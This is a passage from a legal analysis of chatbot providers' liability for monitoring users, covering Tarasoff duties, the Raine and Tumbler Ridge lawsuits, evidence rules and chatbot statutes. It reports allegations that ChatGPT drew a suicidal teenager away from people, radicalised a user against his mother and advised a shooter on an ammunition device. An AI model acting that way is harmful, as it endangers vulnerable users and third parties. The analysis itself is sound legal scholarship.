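The law generally imposes no duty to control other people. One exception is a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the victim. The leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a psychologist at a university hospital that he planned to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her.

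The California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim once they determine, or should have determined under the standards of their profession, that the patient presents a serious danger of violence. Depending on the facts, they might have to warn the victim, call the police or take other steps.

The plaintiffs in Tumbler Ridge can point to some similarities between OpenAI and a therapist. People tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a therapist, and trained staff at OpenAI assessed whether this user was dangerous. But a reviewer may know a user only from a few pages of conversation, whereas a therapist knows a patient from treating him. OpenAI also could only close an account or make a report, and could not seek to have the user committed to hospital as a therapist can.

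Another difficulty is that Tarasoff was an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court heard a case about a boy in county custody who had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood if released. The county released him to his mother without telling the police or local parents, and within a day he killed a child. The court held that the county had no duty to warn, because the boy had not threatened a specific person. California's legislature later provided that therapists can be liable for failing to protect someone only if a patient has made a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim.

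*Thompson* helps OpenAI more if Van Rootselaar wrote about violence in general in June 2025 than if she named the school or a person. Her family and former school were easier to identify than an unnamed child, so the plaintiffs might argue that OpenAI could have worked out who was at risk. That argument requires OpenAI to have known a good deal about her life.

The victim was easier to identify in the suit over Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her in Connecticut in 2025. Adams had never used ChatGPT. Her estate alleges that the chatbot radicalised Soelberg against her over months of conversations and should have recognised the danger (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025)). If the conversations repeatedly concerned his mother, OpenAI can hardly argue that nobody could tell who was in danger, though it can still argue that nobody at the company knew what he was saying.

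Courts have recognized more special relationships since *Tarasoff*. In 2018 the California Supreme Court held that universities must use reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. But that relationship was with the victims, and OpenAI had no relationship with the children at the school. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man bought fatal drugs from someone he had met through a website. The Ninth Circuit held that the website's features, which treated all content alike, did not create a duty to him merely by putting the two in touch. Chatbot providers will find it harder to rely on that decision because their models write the replies.

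A *Tarasoff* duty wouldn't make a company liable just for monitoring. The therapist was responsible for dangers he should have recognized as well as those he did. If a court decided that providers have a similar relationship with their users, a provider that never looked at its flags would still have to explain why. But without a flag or some other warning, a plaintiff would struggle to show that a particular user's violence was foreseeable.

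Justice Clark, who dissented in *Tarasoff*, feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that more people would be hospitalised against their will. The same worry applies to chatbots, on a larger scale. In a hypothetical case, reviewers consider 1,000 alarming accounts, and only one of those users would go on to attack anyone. If the company reports all of them, it reports 999 people to the police who would never have attacked anyone. A judge deciding whether to recognise a duty would also have to consider those people.

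### A protective service carried out carelessly

The other route starts with something the company chose to do. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, covers a person who undertakes to provide a service to someone else and should recognise that it is necessary for a third person's protection. If he performs it carelessly, he may be liable for the third person's physical injuries. But the injured person also has to show one of three things:

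1. the carelessness increased the risk of harm;
2. the defendant had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the injured person; or
3. somebody relied on the undertaking, and the harm resulted from that reliance.

Plaintiffs could clearly use this rule against a company that monitors. A provider that flags accounts, trains reviewers and says it refers dangerous users to the police has arguably undertaken to look for threats, while a provider that never offered to do so has not.

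OpenAI could object that it monitors to enforce its own rules, not as a service to anyone else, but its public statements about community safety weaken that objection. It has a stronger argument on the three conditions.

Banning Van Rootselaar without calling the police probably left the people of Tumbler Ridge in no more danger than if OpenAI had never monitored her account. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a man injured at a dangerous junction sued companies involved in a delayed project to install traffic signals there. The California Supreme Court ruled against him on section 324A, partly because the delay had not made the junction more dangerous. The plaintiffs might reply that the ban increased the risk by leading Van Rootselaar to use a new account that OpenAI wasn't watching. They would need evidence that this made her more dangerous.

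OpenAI did not take over the duties of the school or the police. Reliance would also be hard to prove. The plaintiffs would have to show that someone took fewer precautions because they believed OpenAI would report a threat, and few parents in a small northern town are likely to have thought about OpenAI's referral policy.

Even if OpenAI did undertake a duty, that duty would extend only as far as the undertaking. A promise to report imminent and credible threats, for example, does not cover every violent fantasy. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to keep its promises narrow, although a lower threshold for calling the police might save more lives. Plaintiffs would have much better evidence of carelessness if a reviewer decided that a case met the company's own threshold and an executive overruled the decision. British Columbia alleges something close to this, that reviewers recommended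 a report, but a recommendation does not prove that the case met the threshold.

Section 323 of the Restatement has a similar rule for services meant to protect the injured person. Reliance may be easier to prove under that rule if, for instance, a parent let a child use ChatGPT because OpenAI had said it watched for signs of self-harm.

### The flagged messages in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Because Adam was the user, they did not have to establish that OpenAI had a duty to protect a stranger. They mainly allege that ChatGPT cultivated a relationship with him while drawing him away from the people in his life.

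OpenAI's moderation records are central to the complaint. The system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The complaint counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, according to Tech Policy Press. The parents' *First Amended Complaint* describes a decline that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped". Perhaps the most startling allegation in the case, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, is that OpenAI had the technical ability to intervene and did not use it.

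In a copyright case, a filter can show that a company could have blocked an infringing picture. The flags on Adam's messages can serve as similar evidence in a product liability claim. If a program can recognise a conversation about suicide as it happens, his parents can argue that OpenAI could have designed ChatGPT to end the conversation or bring in a person. OpenAI may reply that abruptly ending the conversation sometimes leaves a suicidal user worse off. That is a serious objection to ending the conversation, but not to giving a better response or bringing in a person.

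The parents amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had relaxed safeguards against conversations about self-harm in the months before Adam died. Their lawyers said this changed the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. The parents will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them (TIME, 2025). A record of a deliberate decision to weaken a safeguard would be better evidence of that than automated flags, however many there were.

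OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and had told him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had described years of suicidal thoughts that began before he used the chatbot (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). In the weeks before he died, he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

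These points all come from the chat history that the parents also rely on. Without those records, OpenAI could say much less about causation. But the 100 referrals can also be used against it, because they suggest that the model repeatedly detected the danger and still continued the conversation.

Some allegations about stored conversations concern product design rather than misuse monitoring. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI tracked and stored every word of the plaintiff's manic delusions and built a psychiatric profile of him to keep him coming back to the model. A company can store conversations to personalise its product without checking them for danger. If true, the allegation is evidence of a harmful design, but it does not show that anyone at OpenAI had noticed he was ill.

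### OpenAI's defenses and the early rulings

OpenAI first responded to the Tumbler Ridge suits with dozens of motions to dismiss, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It also argued that much of the evidence about causation is in the province and beyond a California court's power to compel (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). This suggests that OpenAI will say others could have prevented the shooting. That argument would have merit, because *Tarasoff* itself shows that a report to the police may not be enough.

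Moving the Tumbler Ridge litigation to Canada could change which law applies. The Supreme Court of Canada is also cautious about duties to control other people. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), it held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to a person injured by a guest who drove home drunk. But it distinguished those hosts from businesses that have implicit responsibilities to the public, and the plaintiffs would presumably argue that OpenAI belongs in that group.

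In a Florida suit by a woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). OpenAI also argued that the First Amendment bars the suit, which the widow disputed in October (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI will find it harder to call the Tumbler Ridge shooting unforeseeable, because its staff had discussed whether to alert the police eight months earlier.

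The September plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter. California courts require them to show that OpenAI actually knew of the planned attack and substantially helped with it, which is much harder than proving carelessness. *Taamneh* failed partly because the social media companies were only remotely connected to the attack. Here the plaintiffs can point to a flag on the attacker's own account, and they allege that ChatGPT helped her. Mother Jones reported, citing unnamed sources, that the chatbot gave her advice on improving a 3D-printed ammunition device. But OpenAI may have known of violent conversations on the banned account without knowing of any on the new one.

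Several judges have ruled in chatbot injury cases, but none of the three rulings described here establishes that a provider must call the police about a user it has flagged. In May 2025, in a suit over a Florida teenager's suicide, Judge Anne Conway let wrongful death and other claims proceed against Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025)). Those claims concerned the product's design and its marketing to children. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit over the Soelberg killing while a related state case went ahead, because he doubted that the state case would resolve it (Courthouse News). In December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on the secrecy of the Tumbler Ridge chat logs.

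Many other suits against OpenAI are now coordinated in San Francisco's state court as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, expected three more suits it filed in October to join. A ruling on duty there could affect a large share of the litigation, though the Tumbler Ridge suits are in federal court.

### What a flag proves

A flag proves that a system scored a message above a set threshold, but not that a person read the message, that the score was right or that the user would act. The system's confidence was 50 percent or lower for 196 of Adam Raine's 377 flagged messages.

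These figures describe single messages, however, and the parents have a stronger argument about the total number of flagged messages. A novelist or a worried friend might send one ambiguous message, but hundreds from one teenager are much harder to explain innocently, and a reviewer who saw them together would probably have been alarmed. A company that scores each message but never adds up the scores for an account may therefore have missed a pattern in its own records.

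If nobody read the flags, it is hard to say that OpenAI actually knew Adam was in danger, but negligence does not require actual knowledge. A jury could decide that a reasonable company would have reviewed an account with so many warnings, and that OpenAI should therefore have known about the danger. This standard differs significantly from the one in *Concord v. Anthropic*, where Judge Lee used guardrail allegations to satisfy a test of actual knowledge.

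The Tumbler Ridge evidence is different because people at OpenAI reviewed the account, so the plaintiffs don't have to argue about whether a database entry counts as knowledge. They need the reviewers' notes, any recommendation, and any reasons the executives gave. Those records could also help OpenAI if they show that trained reviewers studied the conversations carefully and reasonably concluded that no attack was imminent.

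The second account is the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case that OpenAI had knowledge, because OpenAI missed it, but it may better support their case that the company was careless. OpenAI had decided that this person should not use ChatGPT, and its system for keeping her out failed. An ordinary failure rate would not prove carelessness, so the plaintiffs would have to show that a reasonable company would have caught her, perhaps because she reused an email address, a device or a payment card.

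### Getting the logs into court

Plaintiffs can obtain these records through discovery, in which Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 lets each side demand material that is relevant to a claim or defense, not privileged, and proportionate to the needs of the case. A particular user's conversations will nearly always qualify, whether or not anyone at the company read them before the lawsuit.

In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Within days, Judge Kahn ordered the company to keep the account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs by April 17 (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

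Records given to opposing lawyers may also become public. OpenAI and Altman asked Judge Corley to seal all of Van Rootselaar's conversations. On December 3 she refused and ordered the conversations released on December 8, except for narrow redactions and the passages on weapons and explosives. She called the blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already reported many of the conversations. OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, but Corley found that OpenAI had not shown the Act applies to ChatGPT.

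Regulators can also ask for records. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce records related to the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the company has challenged the order in the province's Supreme Court (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that routine internal safety reviews should be kept from opponents in a lawsuit because staff would otherwise write less candidly. An injured seaman had sought the minutes of a ship's safety committee meetings. The court reasoned partly that companies already have good reasons to review safety, including avoiding lawsuits. A chatbot provider's weekly report on dangerous accounts would probably get no more protection. Privilege does cover communications that seek legal advice from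 a lawyer, but copying a lawyer on a routine safety report does not make it privileged.

Deleting the records after a lawsuit becomes likely is worse for a company than keeping them. Federal judges can penalize a party for losing electronic evidence it should have preserved. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavorable to the company. Adopting a short retention period for privacy reasons before any dispute is much safer.

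### Repairs made after an injury

Companies often improve their safeguards after an injury, and a plaintiff would like to present the improvement as an admission that the old safeguards were inadequate. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a later measure would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to keep companies from leaving a hazard in place for fear of how a repair will look at trial.

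If, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI lowered its threshold for calling the police, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 would bar the plaintiffs from using the new policy in federal court to prove that the old one was careless. But if OpenAI testified that a lower threshold would have been unworkable, the plaintiffs could probably use the new policy to show that one was feasible. Rule 407 wouldn't keep out Altman's apology, because an apology isn't a safety measure.

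Rule 407 does not cover measures taken before the injury. OpenAI's moderation scores, its June 2025 review and its ban all came before the February 2026 shooting, so the rule would not exclude them from evidence. It also would not exclude a decision to weaken a safeguard before the injury, such as the one the Raines allege.

When a product changes every few weeks, a repair made after one injury is already in place when the next one happens. If OpenAI improved its detection of dangerous users in the summer of 2025, it did so after Adam Raine's death but before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Rule 407 could keep the improvement from being used to prove fault in a federal case about Adam, but offer no protection in the suits over Tumbler Ridge. The rule therefore gives a company some protection when it responds to a past injury, but not when it finds problems before anyone is hurt.

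The Raines sued in state court, where California's rule is narrower than the federal one. California Evidence Code section 1151 excludes later repairs as proof of negligence or culpable conduct, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's Supreme Court held that it does not apply to strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. A state jury in San Francisco might therefore hear about a safety improvement that a federal jury there would not. OpenAI still has strong reasons to make the improvement, because leaving a known danger in place would expose it to claims from later victims.

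### Safety claims in the state suits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful, especially to children. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the complaints share large identical passages, although the states filed them separately.

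The states use OpenAI's safety measures against it mainly by comparing them with what it told the public. They say users can easily get around some of the guardrails, and that whistleblowers and internal watchdogs had given the company reason to know of the dangers. They also cite its 12+ and 13+ age ratings for the ChatGPT app, and say it did not fulfil a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research.

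In this kind of claim, a weak guardrail is evidence that a safety promise was misleading, and an internal warning is evidence that the company had reason to know it. The states do not have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to a particular victim. The company's best defense would be monitoring data showing that its statements were accurate when it made them. If the data show that they were inaccurate, the company can reduce its risk by fixing the safeguards or by promising less. Promising less is cheaper, and a company that promises less does not need to stop monitoring.

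## Laws that require monitoring or protect those who do it

Promising less lowers a company's legal risk only where no statute sets a minimum. Legislatures have begun to set minimums for chatbots, mostly for particular dangers such as suicide. Older laws on online services usually let companies decide whether to look for unlawful material, and set out what they had to do once they found it.

### Reporting without searching

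Section 2258A of the federal criminal code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires an online provider to report an apparent offence involving child sexual abuse material as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining "actual knowledge" of it. The report goes to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes it to the police, and the provider must preserve the contents for a year. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing and willful failure to report, and up to $1 million for later ones. But under subsection (f), nothing in the section requires a provider to monitor its users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for the material.

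Section 2258A requires a company to report and preserve the illegal pictures it finds, but not to look for them. If two companies each store the same 1,000 illegal pictures and only one scans its files, finding 900, that company must report and preserve those 900 and risks a fine if it ignores them. The section requires nothing of the company that never scans. Congress increased the scanning company's burden in 2024 by raising the maximum fines, which had been $150,000 and $300,000, and extending the preservation period, which had been 90 days, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code.

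In practice, the incentive not to look is weaker than this suggests. The fines are for knowing and willful failures to report, so the company at real risk is one that scans and then doesn't report what it finds. A company that does report faces little legal risk, because a neighbouring section, 2258B, largely protects providers from lawsuits over their reports.

A duty to search could also make prosecution harder. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and a defendant could argue that a company was acting for the government if a statute forced it to search. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit rejected that argument about Google's scanning, which was voluntary. A year later, in *United States v. Wilson*, the Ninth Circuit held that investigators needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known images, because no Google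 employee had viewed them.

Section 2258A allows, but does not require, a provider to report that somebody is planning to abuse a child, and it does not cover threats of other violence. Whether a chatbot maker is a "provider" is also uncertain. The definition uses categories from federal communications privacy law, and Judge Corley found in December that OpenAI had not shown that one part of that law, the Stored Communications Act, applies to ChatGPT. If OpenAI does show this in a later case, it will find it harder to deny that the reporting duty applies to it.

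### Europe's protection for voluntary searches

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, protects services that search for illegal content. Under Article 6, a company that stores users' material is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, provided it acts quickly once it knows. Under Article 7, a service does not lose this protection "solely because" it searches for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and diligently. Article 8 forbids EU countries from imposing a general obligation on services to monitor what users store or send.

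Article 7 protects a service when it searches for illegal content, but not when it fails to act on what it finds. A service that finds an illegal file and leaves it online has knowledge under Article 6, and the Act's preamble confirms that a service can acquire knowledge through its own investigations. The Act would have protected Prodigy for screening its message boards, but not for keeping a post that one of its Board Leaders had read and recognised as unlawful. American courts reached a similar position on copyright for hosting services in the YouTube and Vimeo cases, without any clause like Article 7.

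Article 18 requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect that someone has committed, or is likely to commit, a crime threatening a person's life or safety. Section 2258A does not require this. Suspicion is a much lower standard than the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI looked for in the Tumbler Ridge account. Again, the duty begins when the company becomes aware of the information, so a company that reviews more conversations will have more to report.

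These rules may apply only partly to a chatbot. They cover information that a user provides, which describes a saved prompt fairly well but the chatbot's answer less clearly, because the company's own model produces it.

### Whether Section 230 covers a model's answers

American law has the same difficulty, because Section 230(c)(1) protects a service only for information from "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that anyone else wrote ChatGPT's replies to Adam Raine, whereas a message board can point to the users who wrote its posts.

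A chatbot company could argue that Section 230 protects it because the model only rearranges other people's text, or because the user's prompt determined the reply. This is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page or corrects the spelling in a user's sentence, but much weaker when the model composes advice that appears in no source. At the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI output might not be protected if it goes beyond selecting or analysing other people's content, though a remark at argument is not a ruling. Companies have not been confident of this protection either. Character Technologies relied on the First Amendment, not Section 230, when it tried to dismiss the suit over the Florida teenager's suicide.

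In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to remove Section 230 protection from claims involving generative AI. It did not pass. The bill does little to show that this protection exists, although a company could argue that there would otherwise be nothing to remove. Sponsors often propose bills to settle a doubt, and a failed bill is poor evidence of what Congress meant when it passed Section 230 in 1996.

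Section 230(c)(2), the clause on good-faith moderation, is more useful to a provider that monitors, because it applies no matter who wrote the material. If OpenAI mistakenly bans a crime novelist, this clause may defeat the novelist's lawsuit. It would not help OpenAI if a banned user later killed someone and the victim's family sued, because the family would be suing over what OpenAI failed to do.

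Section 512(c), the copyright safe harbor for hosting, has a similar limit. It applies to infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user", and generating a picture is not storing it.

### Detecting suicidal users

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. It probably includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT, because it depends on what a system can do, not on how the company advertises it.

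An operator may let such a chatbot talk to users only if the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details.

Accounts of SB 243 often describe a broader duty than its text contains. CalMatters (2025) reported that companies would have to monitor chats for signs of suicidal ideation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, describes SB 243 as requiring protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to" such ideation. Those words come from the provision on annual reports, which operators must begin filing in July 2027. The operative duty does not mention monitoring. But the law in effect requires detection, because a chatbot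 cannot refer a suicidal user to a hotline unless software recognises what the user has written. It does not require an employee to read the conversation or the company to call anyone, and it does not cover threats against other people.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, is more explicit. Operators must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm and for referring the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California also lets anyone injured by an operator's violation of its law sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* singles out this right to sue for its potential to produce large damages claims. It is unclear whether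 each missed referral is a separate violation. If it is, an injured user whose chatbot missed 200 referrals could claim $200,000 without proving the amount of their losses.

SB 243 also had the same weakness as section 2258A. Its special duties toward children applied only when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor, so an operator could avoid them by not finding out. In September 2026 California enacted SB 1119, which deletes those provisions. Starting in July 2027, the California Legislature's *SB 1119* (2026) instead requires an operator to assess and document the risks to minors before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The operator must also submit to independent audits. Public prosecutors and children who have suffered actual harm can sue to enforce the law. An operator will therefore have to consider the risks to children even if it has never identified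 a child among its users.

### Frontier models and catastrophic incidents

The state laws on the most advanced models require much less detection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such an incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

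Most misuse will never meet these definitions. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so helping a user plan a shooting that kills eight people would not ordinarily qualify. SB 53 also lets developers decide how hard to look for incidents, although they face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow their published frameworks. Only the attorney general can seek that penalty. Employees can sue over retaliation for reporting dangers, but the law gives injured members of the public no claim.

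New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It similarly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general enforces it, and injured people cannot sue under it.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring surveillance of how people use a model. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them adversarially, reduce the risks, and "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to do so. An incident counts as serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one person's death, a far lower threshold than California's. A company has to look for such incidents to keep track of them, but Article 55 does not explicitly require it to screen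 every conversation.

A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how a provider can comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to monitor their models after release and to send an initial report within 10 days of learning that a model was involved in a death. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. The Act itself gives victims no right to compensation.

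Under SB 53 and the European code, the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when a company discovers it or becomes aware of it. The company's monitoring logs can therefore be evidence that it reported too late. A developer with poor detection may never trigger the deadline, though in Europe it would then have to explain how it was tracking incidents.

### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge shooting led to demands for a Canadian law. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* urged ministers to regulate consumer chatbots immediately, noting that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account. But compulsory monitoring had already met opposition in Canada. Geist (2026), a law professor, recalls that a 2021 government consultation floated proactive monitoring and rapid reports to the police, and that critics warned companies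 would report too many people and watch lawful speech. A later online harms bill therefore included safeguards for private messages and against a duty to search. Geist thinks extending the bill to chatbots would reopen the dispute.

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), in June 2026. Section 51 would require a chatbot to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available if the user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to harm themselves, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure another person. Unlike California's law, the section covers threats to others. It would apply to chatbots with more than a set number of users, and to smaller ones that the government designates.

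Yet the bill would not have required OpenAI to call the police. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) explains that an operator must submit a safety plan that discloses its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, along with statistics on the notifications it made. A company with no criteria could apparently say so. The law firm also notes that the bill does not require operators to search proactively for harmful content. This is hard to reconcile with section 51, because software must examine every message to recognise the dangerous ones.

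In the Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, Luke Neilson, whose advocacy group is campaigning against the bill, predicts that companies facing large penalties will monitor everything and report doubtful cases to the police. He is right about the monitoring. The reporting is less certain, because the bill penalises a company for failing to interrupt a conversation, not for failing to report it, and a company could run monitoring software without showing anyone the results. Still, a company that has to publish its criteria for reporting to the police may feel pressure to adopt some.

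Penalties for violations could reach 3 percent of global revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater. An operator would have a defense if it had exercised due diligence, and its monitoring records would be the obvious proof. People could make submissions about a chatbot to a new regulator, but the remedies Osler lists do not include a private suit for damages.

None of this is law yet. By December 5 the bill had one day of committee testimony left, and the committee planned to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form, but it leaves dozens of key issues to later regulations (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). Other measures may follow. British Columbia's attorney general has asked for a Criminal Code change to make AI companies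 accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September that Parliament would address AI safety, but did not make clear whether he meant C-34 or something new (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

### Proposals in the US Congress

Two federal bills from 2025 show how Congress could expand AI developers' liability or limit it. The AI LEAD Act, by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer under federal product liability rules. A plaintiff could argue that better monitoring was a reasonable alternative design, much as Anderson proposes for copyright. The RISE Act, by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their products.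 To qualify, a developer would have to publish documentation about the model but would not have to monitor how people use it.

As introduced, neither bill expressly requires companies to look for misuse, keeps the results of a voluntary search out of court, or includes an American equivalent of Article 7.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Must the provider detect misuse? | What must it publish or report? | Can injured people sue under it? |
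|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 2258A | In force | No | Child sexual abuse material it knows of | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 7, 8 and 18 | In force | No general duty | Suspected crimes threatening life or safety | Not under these articles |
| California SB 243 | In force; annual reports from July 2027 | In effect, for suicide and self-harm | Its protocol, then yearly referral counts | Yes |
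| California SB 1119 | Enacted; main duties from July 2027 | Must assess risks to minors | Risk assessments and audits | Yes, children who suffer actual harm |
| New York companion law | In force | Yes, for suicide and self-harm | No incident reports | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | No express duty to screen users | Safety framework and critical incidents | No, except whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No express duty to screen users | Safety plan and incidents | No |
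| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Must keep track of serious incidents | Serious incidents | No |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | In committee | In effect, for suicide, self-harm and threats to others | Safety plan, including any police criteria | None listed |

### When every provider has a monitor

When the law requires monitoring, a plaintiff can prove less from the fact that a company does it. The music publishers' argument from Anthropic's guardrails and the film studios' argument from Midjourney's nudity filter are both somewhat stronger because the companies chose to build these safeguards. If California requires every companion chatbot to recognise suicidal users, a company's detector is evidence only that it obeyed the law.

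SB 243 makes the lack of a detector much stronger evidence against an operator. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute and caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to a person the statute was meant to protect. A suicidal user's family could invoke that presumption against an operator that lacked the protocol SB 243 requires, as well as suing under SB 243 itself. A company could therefore no longer expect to gain by not monitoring, at least for self-harm.

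The detector's records are as useful to a plaintiff under SB 243 as they were before it. The law was not in force when Adam Raine died, but his case shows how it would work. OpenAI could cite ChatGPT's repeated advice to seek help as evidence of a working referral protocol. His parents could still use the flagged messages to argue that a reasonable company would have done more than repeat the referral. Section 22606 allows this because it leaves an operator's duties under other laws unchanged.

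The required reports and audits add to the evidence available to plaintiffs. SB 243's annual reports will give the number of referrals but no information about individual users, so a plaintiff could not use them to find a particular conversation. But they would show that the company counts such conversations and must have data behind the total. An audit under SB 1119 could be more damaging if it identified a weakness that the operator did not fix. The attorney general's copy of the audit is confidential, but a plaintiff may still be able to demand the operator's own copy.

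In Europe, too, companies may be at a disadvantage if they have no records. A new EU directive on defective products covers software, and member countries must apply it to products sold from December 9, 2026. Under the directive, a judge can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the judge will presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

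Under these laws, companies in the United States can mostly choose whether to monitor for misuse such as fraud, stalking or plans for a shooting. A plaintiff can therefore still present a company's monitoring as evidence of what the company was able to see.

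## What each rule does to a developer's decision to monitor

A company deciding whether to monitor has to consider what the monitor costs and how plaintiffs could use its records. Going without a monitor may cost more than running one if a court decides that the company should have been looking. An invented example shows how much the decision depends on the legal rule.

### One hundred harmful uses

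Suppose people misuse a hosted model 100 times in one year. Each misuse causes $50,000 of harm, which the provider must pay for if it is liable. For $1 million a year, the provider can run a monitor that would stop 70 of these misuses, detect 10 without stopping them, and miss 20.

If the provider is liable only for incidents it knows about, it pays $1 million for the monitor and $500,000 in damages for the 10 incidents it saw. Without the monitor, it would pay nothing because it wouldn't know about any incidents. If liability requires intent, as contributory infringement has since *Cox*, a provider that doesn't encourage misuse owes no damages whether or not it monitors, so monitoring costs it $1 million and saves it nothing in damages.

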